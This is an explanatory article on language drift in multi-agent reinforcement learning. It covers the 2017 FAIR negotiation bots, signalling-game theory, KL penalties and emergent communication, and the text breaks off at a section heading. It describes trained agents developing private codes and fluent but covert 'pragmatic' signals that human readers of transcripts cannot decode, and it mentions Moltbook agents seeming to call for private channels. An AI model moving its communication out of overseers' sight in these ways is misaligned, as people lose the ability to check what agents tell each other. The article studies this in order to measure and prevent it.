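# Language drift in multi-agent reinforcement learning

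## The 2017 negotiation agents and the basic terms

Language drift occurs when an agent's messages move away from natural language, in form or meaning, as it trains on a task. An agent here is a program that takes in information, sends messages and makes decisions. Drift appears in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act together and a numerical reward for the outcome shapes their later behavior. If the reward depends only on the outcome, and the agents learn from one another, nothing in the training ties their words to the meanings people give them. Their messages may become unreadable to outsiders, or may remain fluent English but take on different meanings. Either change is a problem if agents need to talk with people, or if people need to check what agents tell each other.

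The best-known case of language drift comes from Facebook AI Research (FAIR). In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried to build a program that could bargain with people in English. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few items, trained neural networks to imitate those dialogues, and then had the networks practise negotiating with each other to get better deals. In one version of that practice, the networks' English deteriorated. Lewis and colleagues mentioned this in one sentence, but newspapers covered it for much of the summer.

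### The game and its reward

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player also sees a private list of what each item is worth to them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item has value to at least one player and some have value to both, so they cannot both score 10. The players take turns writing messages. When one marks that they have a deal, each separately enters the division as they understood it. Each player scores the value of the items they receive if the entries match, and both score 0 if they conflict. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score 0.

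In one game, a person and the strongest agent divided one book, one hat and three balls. For the person, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2. For the agent, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The agent first offered the balls in return for the hat and the book. The person refused and asked for only the book, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. The agent repeated its first demand in different words, and the person accepted after checking that the deal included all three balls. The agent scored 10 points and the person 6. This deal was Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could gain without the other losing. The person's proposal was not Pareto optimal, because both sides scored higher under the final deal.

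The points are the task reward, a score that depends on the outcome of the task and not on the wording of the messages. An agent that earns ten points gets the same reward whether it negotiated in English or in gibberish.

The human dialogues came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned 15 cents a dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. A typical dialogue had between six and seven turns of seven or eight words each, so the data covered only a narrow range of English.

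### From imitation to reward

Training had two stages. The first was pretraining, which means training on human text or dialogues before introducing any task reward. The network read the item values and the dialogue so far and learned to predict the next word a person would write. Another part of the network read the finished dialogue and predicted how the items would be divided.

This stage produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action, given what the agent has seen. For a negotiating agent, most actions are words, and the policy can be written p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g), the probability of word xₜ given the earlier words and the goals g. Each agent used the same network to read and write, so it alternated between the roles of speaker, which sends a message, and listener, which acts on it. Many other experiments give the two roles to separate agents.

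Imitation produced fluent English and weak bargaining. The agents gave in too easily, and people beat them by 5.8 points to 4.7 on average.

The second stage was self-play, in which agents interact with copies of themselves or with other learning agents instead of people. Agent A bargained with agent B, and after each dialogue a policy gradient method adjusted A. Methods of this type raise the probability of messages and actions that were followed by high reward. Lewis and colleagues used the oldest of them, REINFORCE. Its credit for a word at position t, in a dialogue of length T, rests on the term

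γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score in that game, μ is the running average of past scores, and γ, set at 0.95, gives words near the end more weight. Suppose the running average is 6 and the agent lands a deal worth 10. The last word then gets a credit of 4, and a word ten places earlier gets about 2.4. Every word that A wrote in that dialogue becomes more probable in the same context, including words that had no part in the success. After a failed negotiation the credit starts from −6 and all of them become less probable.

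In a post accompanying the paper, Facebook said that the agent learns from imitation how language maps to meaning, and learns from reward which of the available sentences to send. But both stages adjust the same weights, so a reward step meant to change the choice of sentence can also change the mapping.

Lewis and colleagues also added a technique called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the agent generates ten candidates, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the best average score. Rollouts do not change the agent's weights.

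They tested four agents on new scenarios, against the pretrained imitation agent and against people. Each pair of scores gives the agent's points first and its partner's second. Failed negotiations count as 0, except in columns that cover only agreed deals.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Against people, agreed deals only | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 – 5.5 | 4.7 – 5.8 | 6.2 – 7.6 | 76.5% |
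| With reward training | 7.1 – 4.2 | 4.3 – 5.0 | 6.4 – 7.5 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 – 5.1 | 5.2 – 5.4 | 7.1 – 7.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 – 4.2 | 4.6 – 4.2 | 8.0 – 7.1 | 57.2% |

The agent with both techniques outscored its human partners. Reward training alone raised the agent's score to 7.1 points against the imitation agent, but against people it scored 4.3, below the 4.7 of the plain imitation agent. The claim in the paper's introduction that agents trained with reinforcement learning beat imitation agents in negotiations with humans therefore holds for this agent only if one counts only agreed deals, or compares the gap between the agent's score and its partner's. Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed deals to hard bargaining. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the imitation agent, but people often preferred to walk away with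 nothing.

Their English, at least, held up. The human partners believed that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to notice otherwise.

### Why the second agent stayed fixed

The English stayed close to human language because Lewis and colleagues took two precautions. They kept agent B as a copy of the imitation agent and did not train it on the games, because updating both agents had led to divergence from human language. They also followed every four reward-driven updates with one supervised update, a training step that makes the agent imitate the human dialogues.

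A frozen partner keeps the language close to human usage because it learned its responses from human data. If A writes something odd, B responds roughly as the people in its training data would, so A seldom gets more reward than it would for a plain sentence.

Suppose both agents are learning. A happens to write "hat hat" in a game where it values the hat, B happens to concede the hat, and the deal is better than average for both. The update makes A more likely to write "hat hat" in such games and B more likely to concede on reading it. The next such game is then more likely to go the same way, which strengthens the habit. After thousands of dialogues, the two share a protocol, a mapping from situations to messages and from messages to actions, that works only for them. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation. The reward never penalized the worsening English, because it doesn't specify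 which word stands for what.

Agents can drift from English with no pressure to leave it, if nothing keeps them using it. There is little support in the reward for the popular explanation that these agents left English because a private code was more efficient. The reward contains no term for brevity, and the surviving samples of drifted text are full of repetition.

Each supervised update provides such a pull by moving the word probabilities back towards what people wrote. The human dialogues also teach the agent human bargaining habits along with human grammar, which is likely a drawback.

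The paper provides little evidence of drift. Lewis and colleagues give no score, transcript or learning curve for the runs in which both agents learned. They do not test the frozen partner and the supervised updates separately, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributed. The table also shows a drawback of the frozen partner. An agent that practises against one unchanging opponent learns that opponent's weaknesses, and people do not share all of them. Researchers have since returned to the same game with large language models in self-play.

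### The press story of summer 2017

The exchange that made the experiment famous appeared in a June 2017 article by Adrienne LaFrance for *The Atlantic*, not in the paper. Nextgov's reprint, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), includes it in full. Two agents, Bob and Alice, send six messages each. Bob's are mostly variations on "i can i i everything else", with a changing number of i's. Alice's all begin with "balls have" and go on to repeat "to me". A spokesperson for the lab told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a successful deal. In other runs, after adjustments, the agents' messages stayed readable but the agents bargained badly.

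Nobody has shown what the messages meant. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, suggested at the time that an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026) goes further and interprets one of Bob's lines as a claim to three items, with the rest for Alice (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Confirming that would require checking over many games whether the number of i's tracks the number of items Bob receives, and Kahn cites no such check. Batra warned that no one is bilingual in AI and human languages (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*).

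Some of the repetition may carry no information, because networks that generate text word by word can fall into loops. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman noted that the exchange closely resembled Google Translate's output when users fed it nonsense. Alice's six messages are nearly identical, which is consistent with a loop. Bob's vary more, so a partial code is still possible.

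The most quoted explanation, Batra's remark that "there was no reward to sticking to English language", comes from Wilson's (2017) article in the magazine *Fast Co. Design*, dated 14 July. Snopes, the fact-checking site, reprints the passage. The remark fits the abandoned runs but not the agents in the paper, which had regular imitation steps to keep them close to English. Wilson also called the set-up a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and a second learns to tell them from real data, but Lewis and colleagues did not use that method.

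By the end of July, news outlets were presenting the story as an emergency. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) collected examples, including a British tabloid that asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian broadcaster that spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". According to these reports, Facebook had rushed to switch the programs off after they invented a language.

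Batra replied on his Facebook page on 31 July. The Indian fact-checkers at BOOM report that he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" because it treated changing an experiment's parameters as if it were unplugging an AI. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), he added that agents inventing their own languages are an established research subject, with publications going back decades. More generally, Netimperative quotes him as saying that agents set to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward".

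The reports had some basis. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots no longer used English words as people do, and had then applied further techniques, because the aim was to build bots that could talk with people. He said that there was no panic and that the project continued. The dates support his account. Facebook had already explained why the researchers kept the second agent fixed in a post on 14 June, more than six weeks before the headlines about a shutdown.

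The episode came up again in early 2026, when some posts on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post, seemed to call for private channels. As Kahn points out, the 2017 agents changed their language because training was changing their weights, while the weights of the finished models on Moltbook stayed fixed. The posts were therefore not language drift in the sense used here.

### Three kinds of drift

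Messages can drift in grammar, in the meaning of words, or in what a listener concludes from a sentence. Only drift in grammar is easy to see, so Bob and Alice's visibly wrong messages are a misleading example of drift in general. The examples below are invented and all use one game, in which the pool contains two hats, one book and three balls, and the hats are valuable to the speaker.

**Structural drift**, which some papers call syntactic drift, is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, the speaker writes "hat hat me me ball you", and the trained listener hands over the hats. A person would find the sentence hard to read but might still guess its meaning, because "hat" still means hat.

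**Semantic drift** is the use of words in ways that do not fit their ordinary meaning. For example, the speaker writes, in perfect English, "I would like the book, please". A person would hand over the book, but the trained listener hands over both hats, because "book" has come to stand for them over thousands of games.

In **pragmatic drift**, the message stays fluent and literally true, but the trained listener interprets it differently from a person. For example, the speaker truthfully writes "There are three balls in the pool". The trained listener concludes that the speaker is claiming the hats, because games that opened with this sentence have always ended that way. A person would take it as a plain remark or a sign of interest in the balls. The words keep their dictionary meanings, so a reader of the transcript would find nothing to correct, and evidence of this drift has to come from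 experiments with human listeners.

Real messages can show more than one kind of drift at once. The published negotiation agents also had a milder fault, close to the second definition. The agent with both reward training and rollouts often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this from the human dialogues, where such openings usually came at the end and partners rarely kept bargaining after them, so its own model of conversation predicted that an offer opening this way would be accepted. Co-adaptation cannot explain the habit, because the listener was frozen throughout training. A speaker can change how it uses a word on its own if its model of the listener predicts that the new use will earn more reward.

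### Measuring drift

Researchers mostly rely on three measures, and each has blind spots.

One measure is overlap with a reference, where a program counts how much of a correct sentence written by a person reappears in the agent's message. The standard score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. The World Economic Forum's *AI won't replace human translators yet. Here are 3 reasons why* (2018) explains that BLEU rates a candidate by its similarity to a human professional's work. It usually compares single words and runs of two, three and four words, combines the shares that match, and penalises messages that are too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100.

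BLEU can score a sentence that asks for the wrong item far above a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "I would like the two hats", the message "I would like the two books" matches five of six single words, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three runs of four, which gives a BLEU of about 76. The message "Both hats should go to me" scores 0 because it shares only one word with the reference and no pairs. BLEU works best as an average over many sentences, and it needs references, which exist for translation but not for negotiation, where there is no single right thing to write next.

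Another measure is likelihood under a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers usually report it as perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. A language model trained on human text and then left unchanged can score an agent's messages, and it would give "hat hat me me ball you" a very low probability.

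Lewis and colleagues also measured how well each agent predicted messages that people had written. Perplexity on the test dialogues was 5.47 for the imitation agent and 5.86 after reward training, so the agent moved somewhat away from human language despite both precautions. They caution that this need not mean worse English, since an agent that bargains differently will also expect different sentences. A second test, in which each agent ranked 2,083 human messages, supports this caution. The message the person had actually sent ranked about 522nd on average for the imitation agent, 518th after reward training, and 860th with rollouts added. By this measure, reward training did no harm, and the departure from human language came from planning with rollouts.

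Likelihood detects structural drift well but can miss the other two kinds entirely. For example, "I would like the book, please" is a probable English sentence even if the agents use "book" to mean something else.

The remaining measure is success with a partner from outside the training, either a person or an agent that has never interacted with the one under test. If two agents do well together and badly with outsiders, they may share a private convention in grammar, word meaning or interpretation. This is the only one of the three measures that can expose pragmatic drift. It is also the slowest and most expensive when the outsiders are people, and a low score does not show what caused it. The reward-trained negotiator scored 7.1 points with the imitation agent but 4.3 with people, although its English stayed readable, and Lewis and colleagues blame much of the drop on its stubbornness.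 To attribute such a drop to language, an experimenter has to hold the strategy constant or give the listener a task with no room for strategy, such as picking out the picture that a message describes.

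## Theory: why task reward does not fix the meaning of words

In the 2017 negotiation game, a deal earned the same points whatever words the agents used to reach it, so the reward did not fix what the words meant. Philosophers were studying this problem in the 1960s. The American philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how words can have agreed meanings when nobody ever met to agree on them. He used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and devised a small game that researchers still use to study how protocols form. One version of the game shows when two learning agents will abandon English.

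### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) starts from situations in which people do best by coordinating and could do so in more than one way. Drivers on a two-lane road, for example, care little whether they keep left or right, provided the others do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his view of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring problem of this kind, which lasts because nobody has a reason to depart from it alone. The solution is arbitrary because some other regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it. Word meanings fit this description well. In his foreword to Lewis's book, W. V. Quine remarked that the syllable "big" "could have meant 'small' for all we care".

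The signalling game has a speaker, a listener and n equally likely situations. The speaker sees which situation holds and sends one of n signals, which have no meaning at the start. The listener sees only the signal and chooses one of n acts. Each situation has exactly one right act, and both players score 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 if not.

With two situations and two signals, A and B, each player has four possible rules, two of which ignore the information the player receives. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, give the average score for every pairing:

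| Speaker's rule | Listener does act 1 on A, act 2 on B | Listener does act 2 on A, act 1 on B | Listener ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in situation 1, B in situation 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B in situation 1, A in situation 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Same signal in both situations | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairings of words with meanings score 1. If A is the word "hat" and B is the word "book", one pairing is English and the other is English with the two words swapped, so the score does not distinguish between them.

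With n situations and n signals, a speaker can choose any of the n signals for the first situation, any of the remaining n − 1 for the next, and so on, which gives n × (n − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes. Exactly one listener's rule decodes each code. Three situations allow 6 perfect codes and ten allow 3,628,800. If the signals are ten English words with ten different meanings, only one of those codes is English. Swapping signals in the same way for both players turns any perfect code into another with the same payoff. Huttegger and colleagues explain that this is why Lewis used the game as a model in which meaning is purely conventional.

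A perfect code is also stable, whether it is English or a private code, because the reward falls if only one player departs from it. If a pair has settled on the swapped code and only the speaker returns to English, the pair's score drops from 1 to 0.

The game also has worse equilibria. In a pooling equilibrium, the speaker sends the same signal in every situation and the listener ignores it, so the pair scores 1/n on average. Neither can do better by changing alone. With three or more situations there are also partial pooling equilibria, in which some information gets through. For example, the speaker may send signal 1 in situations 1 and 2 and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably in situation 3, which makes signal 1 ambiguous and signals 2 and 3 synonyms. The listener then always recognizes situation 3 but has to guess between the other two, and the average score is ⅔.

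Learning agents can form a convention without having expectations about each other, although Lewis's own account of convention assumes people who have them. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyzes players who only repeat what has succeeded and don't have to know that the other player exists. The speaker has an urn for each situation, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The speaker draws a ball from the urn for the current situation and sends the matching signal. The listener has an urn for each signal and draws an act in the same way. Both return their balls, and after a success each adds another ball of the type it drew to the same urn. Successful choices become more likely, as they do under a policy gradient.

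Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that this process ends in a perfect code when there are two situations. Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of situations and signals. They proved that the expected score tends to rise and then settles, but can settle below the maximum. The final code may have synonyms, where several signals serve one situation, or bottlenecks, where one signal serves several situations. One of their examples reaches only 80% of the maximum score. Every perfect code also has a positive probability of arising.

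Huttegger and colleagues simulated evolving populations instead of individual learners. In their model, rules spread when they scored above average. With three situations, about 4.7% of random starting points led to partial pooling. In the simulations in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, pooling became more likely when some situations occurred more often than others, as they do in almost any real task.

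If every urn starts with the same contents, each perfect code is equally likely to emerge, because relabelling the signals changes nothing. English then has no advantage. Pretraining amounts to biasing the urns towards English before the first round, and the practical question is how strong that bias has to be.

### How much of a head start English needs

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) answers this for a game with two messages. A speaker sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends either "push red" or "push blue". A listener reads the message and pushes a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

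Each agent consists of a single number. Call the speaker's number S, the probability that it sends the message whose English meaning is right. Call the listener's number L, the probability that it pushes the button the message names. The listener pushes the right button if both agents follow English or if both reverse it, so the expected reward is

J = S × L + (1 − S) × (1 − L)

The second term causes the problem. If one agent says "push blue" when it means red, and its partner pushes red on hearing "push blue", the pair earns full reward.

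Both agents learn by gradient ascent. Each number moves in the direction that raises J, at a speed proportional to how much J would rise. In their derivation Jacob and colleagues use half of J, which slows the learning but does not change where it leads. The rates are then

dS/dt = L − ½
dL/dt = S − ½

The speaker and the listener each move towards English only while the other follows English more than half of the time. Each agent adapts to its partner's current habits, even when those habits differ from English.

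Adding the two equations shows that S + L − 1 keeps its sign and grows exponentially in magnitude. Subtracting them shows that the difference between S and L shrinks. The agents therefore converge on a shared code, and the starting value of S + L determines which one (Proposition 1). If it is below 1, both S and L go to 0 and the meanings end up reversed. If it is above 1, both go to 1 and the agents speak English.

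Suppose the listener starts at 0.6 and the speaker at 0.3. The listener understands English better than chance, but the sum is only 0.9. Solving the equations gives

L(t) = ½ + 0.15e^(−t) − 0.05e^t

The listener crosses one half when 0.15e^(−t) equals 0.05e^t, that is, when e^(2t) = 3. The time is ½ ln 3, or about 0.55.

| Time | Speaker S | Listener L | Expected reward J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
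| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The speaker's English improves slightly at first, because correct English still earns more reward with this listener. But the listener is learning from a speaker that uses the wrong phrase 70% of the time. Once the listener's probability of interpreting a phrase in its English sense falls below one half, the speaker also starts to move away from English. The reward rises throughout, so the run would look successful to a researcher who watched only the learning curve.

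In the same equations, if the listener is frozen at 0.6, the speaker's rate is always +0.1 and it ends up speaking perfect English. The pair then scores only 0.6, because the listener still pushes the wrong button 40% of the time. Letting both agents learn would have raised the score to 1, but they would have lost the English. Lewis and colleagues froze one negotiator to preserve the English, and this small model reproduces both the benefit and the drawback of doing so.

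Proposition 1 cannot fully explain why the negotiation agents drifted, because both started as fluent imitators of people. In the model, two agents that both start above one half never drift, and a listener at 0.9 does not drift with any speaker above 0.1. The size of the vocabulary may explain the difference. A network with thousands of words can be good on average and still be close to chance on rare ones, and those words could drift separately. The model cannot show this because it describes each agent with a single number, so an agent's two messages must keep or lose their meanings together.

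### Two tasks and one listener

Jacob and colleagues then add a second speaker with the opposite task. The new speaker sees the same shapes, but for it the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Both speakers send messages to one listener, and all three agents learn.

Let S₁ and S₂ be the probabilities that the two speakers say "push red" on seeing a triangle. For the original task, English requires S₁ to be 1. For the opposite task it requires S₂ to be 0. The rates become

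dS₁/dt = ½(L − ½)
dS₂/dt = −½(L − ½)
dL/dt = ½(S₁ − S₂)

Suppose both speakers start with the same habit, so S₁ = S₂. Their effects on the listener cancel, and L does not move at first. If L is above one half, S₁ begins to rise and S₂ to fall, because each speaker does better by using the words as the listener understands them. The gap between them then raises L. Proposition 2 states that if the listener starts above one half and the speakers start out equal, the listener never drifts, whatever value the speakers share at the start. For example, if the listener starts at 0.6 and both speakers at 0.3, L rises to 1, whereas with one speaker it fell to 0.

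The speakers' starting habits cancel out across the two tasks. A speaker that says "push blue" for 70% of triangles is correct 70% of the time when blue is the right button, but only 30% of the time when red is. On average, the listener hears English used correctly half of the time, so its own slight preference for English decides the outcome.

If the speakers start unequal, the same equations show that the listener keeps English only if L − ½ starts larger than (S₂ − S₁)/√2. With S₁ at 0.3, S₂ at 0.5 and the listener at 0.6, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is about 0.14, so the condition fails and all three agents end up with reversed meanings. Opposite tasks help, but they do not protect a listener from speakers whose English is poor on average.

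These agents are simple. Jacob and colleagues point out that their one-parameter design builds in the assumption that different messages should trigger different actions. This rules out most of the pooling found in larger games. The agents also follow exact gradients, while real agents estimate gradients from noisy samples of play. The proofs do not cover larger vocabularies or agents with more parameters, although the paper tests multitask training on neural networks in a strategy game.

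### Four causes of drift

The two-message game isolates one way that agents can drift away from English. Drift in larger systems can have at least four causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

In the most basic case, the reward does not depend on wording, so English and many private codes earn the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves a similar result for a single model that answers mathematics problems. Without an added term to constrain it, the model reaches the same best score however it distributes probability among correct answers. When agents talk to each other, such a tie means that small accidents of training determine which wording survives. A weak but steady preference for English would be enough to break the tie.

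In other tasks, a private code earns more reward than English. This can happen if messages are penalized for length, if the human examples were poor, or if a misunderstanding happens to increase reward. Jacob and colleagues suspect the last of these in their strategy game, where spearmen are slightly stronger overall than swordmen. A listener that builds spearmen when told to build a "swordman" gains an advantage, and the meaning of that word shifted more than others. More training makes this kind of drift worse, and to prevent it, a preference for English has to outweigh the extra reward from the code.

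Co-adaptation needs two learners, so freezing one agent stops it. It can happen even if the resulting code is no better than English, as in the reversed game above, where both codes earn a reward of 1.

A single learner can forget language, because reward-driven updates change the same weights that hold its grammar and vocabulary. If a game never requires the past tense, the reward does nothing to preserve it. Signalling games cannot show this forgetting because their agents have no other skill to lose. The closest theoretical result concerns loss of variety in output rather than loss of grammar. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models trained on a pass-or-fail reward with only a weak pull towards the pretrained model. If the network cannot represent the ideal solution, which is the pretrained distribution with the wrong answers removed, training can make it produce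 fewer and fewer of the right answers. The paper calls this conclusion a qualitative prediction.

An experimenter can partly separate these causes. Training with a frozen listener removes co-adaptation but leaves the other causes in place. Training a second pair that must keep to English shows whether the private code earned more reward. Testing an agent on ordinary human text shows what it has forgotten. In the 2017 training, the supervised updates probably counteracted forgetting and also favoured English over codes that would have earned the same reward.

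### What a KL penalty does

Instead of alternating reward with imitation, researchers can charge the agent for moving away from its pretrained language. Let q(m) be the probability that the pretrained speaker gives to message m in some situation, p(m) the probability after training, and r(m) the reward. Training then maximizes

Σ p(m) r(m) − b × Σ p(m) ln[p(m)/q(m)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as the trained speaker favours messages that the pretrained one rarely used. The weight b sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the method to 2017 work that called it "conservative fine-tuning", and notes that staying close to the pretrained model almost always means giving up some reward.

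The best p has a simple formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a term λ(Σ p(m) − 1) to the objective. At the maximum, its slope with respect to each p(m) is zero:

r(m) − b × (ln[p(m)/q(m)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln p(m) = ln q(m) + r(m)/b + a constant that is the same for every message. Taking exponentials,

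p(m) ∝ q(m) × exp(r(m)/b)

Dividing by the sum of the right-hand side over all messages makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is unique for any b above 0 because the objective is strictly concave (*EXACT*, 2026). The speaker multiplies each of its old probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. An extra reward of b multiplies a message's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

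Suppose an English message has probability 0.9 before training and earns 0.8, while a private code has probability 0.001 and earns 1.0. English starts out 900 times as likely. The code's advantage of 0.2 multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.2/b). Counting only these two messages, the code's share at the optimum is:

| Weight b | Factor exp(0.2/b) | Share of the private code |
|---|---|---|
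| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 5.7% |
| 0.03 | 786 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 96% |

The code overtakes English abruptly, when b falls below 0.2/ln 900, or about 0.029. The penalty appears to work almost perfectly when b is above 0.05, but it has nearly stopped working at 0.02. A team that reduces b to get a better score could cross this threshold without seeing any sign of it in the reward.

If the two messages earn the same reward, the penalty keeps English 900 times as likely at any positive b, because the rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. If a code earns more than English, the penalty only helps when b is large enough relative to the code's advantage. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as b approaches 0, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those to which the pretrained model gives nonzero probability. Language models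 usually give every string of words at least a tiny probability, so this restriction excludes very little.

Recent training of large language models uses small KL penalty weights. *ARMOR* (2026) puts standard practice at 0.1 or less and cites 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several projects that improved performance without a KL penalty. These weights can't be compared directly with the example, because doubling all rewards changes the optimum in the same way as halving b. They still suggest that developers often give the task far more weight than closeness to the original model.

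The direction of the divergence leaves another gap. *ARMOR* explains that this form penalizes a model for producing outputs that were unlikely under the pretrained model, but not for abandoning valid outputs that the pretrained model also used. A speaker can therefore narrow its messages to a few stock sentences, all in good English, with little penalty. If it puts all its probability on a sentence that used to have probability 0.1, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 points at b = 0.1 and under 0.05 at b = 0.02.

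### Why the listener stays free

The penalty compares the speaker's messages with those of the pretrained speaker, but does not include the listener's rule for turning messages into actions. In the two-message game, if a very strong penalty holds the speaker at its starting value of 0.3, the listener still moves at a rate of S − ½, or −0.2. The listener's value falls from 0.6 to ½ at time 0.5, slightly sooner than when both agents were learning, and continues to 0. The penalty is zero throughout because the speaker has not changed. A speaker held at 0.9 would pull the listener towards English, so a penalty can protect the listener indirectly if the pretrained speaker is good.

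Words can drift in meaning even when the speaker's English is good. In the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues used, the speaker could choose only among 500 common instructions that people had written, so it could not produce a malformed sentence. The listener still learned to build the wrong units.

A listener can also find information in a choice between sentences that are both true. Suppose a speaker wants either the hats or the book, with equal chance, and both players get 1 point if the listener hands over the right thing. The pretrained speaker opens with "There are three balls in the pool" or "There are six items in the pool", each half of the time, whatever it wants. The listener can only guess, so the pair averages 0.5. After joint training, the speaker mentions the balls when it wants the hats and the six items when it wants the book, and the pair scores 1. The divergence is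 ln 2, or 0.69, so at b = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07 points, while the score rises by 0.5. Both sentences remain fluent, true and common in the pretrained speaker's language, but a person listening in would learn nothing about what the speaker wants. This is pragmatic drift, and a KL penalty only slightly reduces the gain from it.

Whether swapping "push red" and "push blue" raises the divergence also depends on the reference model. A pretrained speaker that receives the triangle as input assigns a higher probability to the message that fits it, so the swap raises the divergence. A general language model that receives only the text may assign the two phrases equal probability, in which case even a complete swap does not raise the divergence.

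Once the listener has changed, even a penalty for swapping the messages may fail to bring the speaker back. Similarly, David Lewis writes that although the highway patrol punishes Americans who drive on the left, he would drive there anyway if he expected everyone else to. The punishment changes the payoffs, but driving on the left and driving on the right both remain possible conventions. Suppose a speaker pretrained to choose the correct English message with probability 0.9 faces a listener that has fully reversed the two messages. Perfect English now earns a task reward of 0. Switching completely to the reversed code earns 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.23 at b = 0.1, so the speaker does better by following the listener.

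A designer can also put a KL penalty on the listener's actions or freeze the listener. Either step keeps the listener's interpretation of messages closer to the one it learned from people, but limits how much it can improve on their play, which may have been poor. In the two-message game, freezing the listener at 0.6 preserved the messages' English meanings but gave up 0.4 points per round.

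## Experiments with agents that start without a language

In a large group of experiments, agents begin with random weights and meaningless symbols, and only the task reward shapes how they use the symbols. Researchers call the resulting protocol emergent communication. These experiments show what kinds of code reward produces by itself and how hard those codes are to read, but they cannot show how a pretrained language erodes, because the agents start without one. Most of the studies below date from 2016 to 2020 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so they are mainly of historical interest.

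### From random messages to a protocol

At first the speaker's symbols are random and, as in a pooling equilibrium, neither agent gains by changing alone. But in any finite run of games, the speaker will by chance send some symbol slightly more often in one situation than in another. The listener learns to use that correlation, and the speaker then earns more reward by repeating the symbol in the same situation, which strengthens the correlation.

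The equations for the two-message game show how quickly this can happen. Let S now be the probability that the speaker sends A for a triangle and B for a square, and L the probability that the listener interprets A and B that way. If both are exactly ½, neither moves. If chance puts S at 0.52 and leaves L at 0.50, the solution is

S(t) = ½ + 0.01(e^t + e^(−t))
L(t) = ½ + 0.01(e^t − e^(−t))

At time 1 the two are at 0.53 and 0.52, which would look like noise to an observer. At time 3 both are at 0.70, and by time 3.9 the code is complete. If S had started at 0.48, the pair would have settled on the opposite code just as fast.

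In larger tasks, agents are much less likely to start communicating successfully by chance. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a useful message earns a reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly. Otherwise the speaker learns to avoid it. They tested this on a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only by flipping a light switch. Any prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has been there. The group scores 1 if that is true and −1 if it is false. By their formula, each of four prisoners has 4^88,572 possible policies.

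The simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning, treats a message as one more action. Each agent's network estimates the future reward for every action and message, and the agent usually picks those with the highest estimates. Three prisoners solved the riddle within 5,000 games. With four prisoners, agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents that could not communicate.

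### Passing the error back through the message

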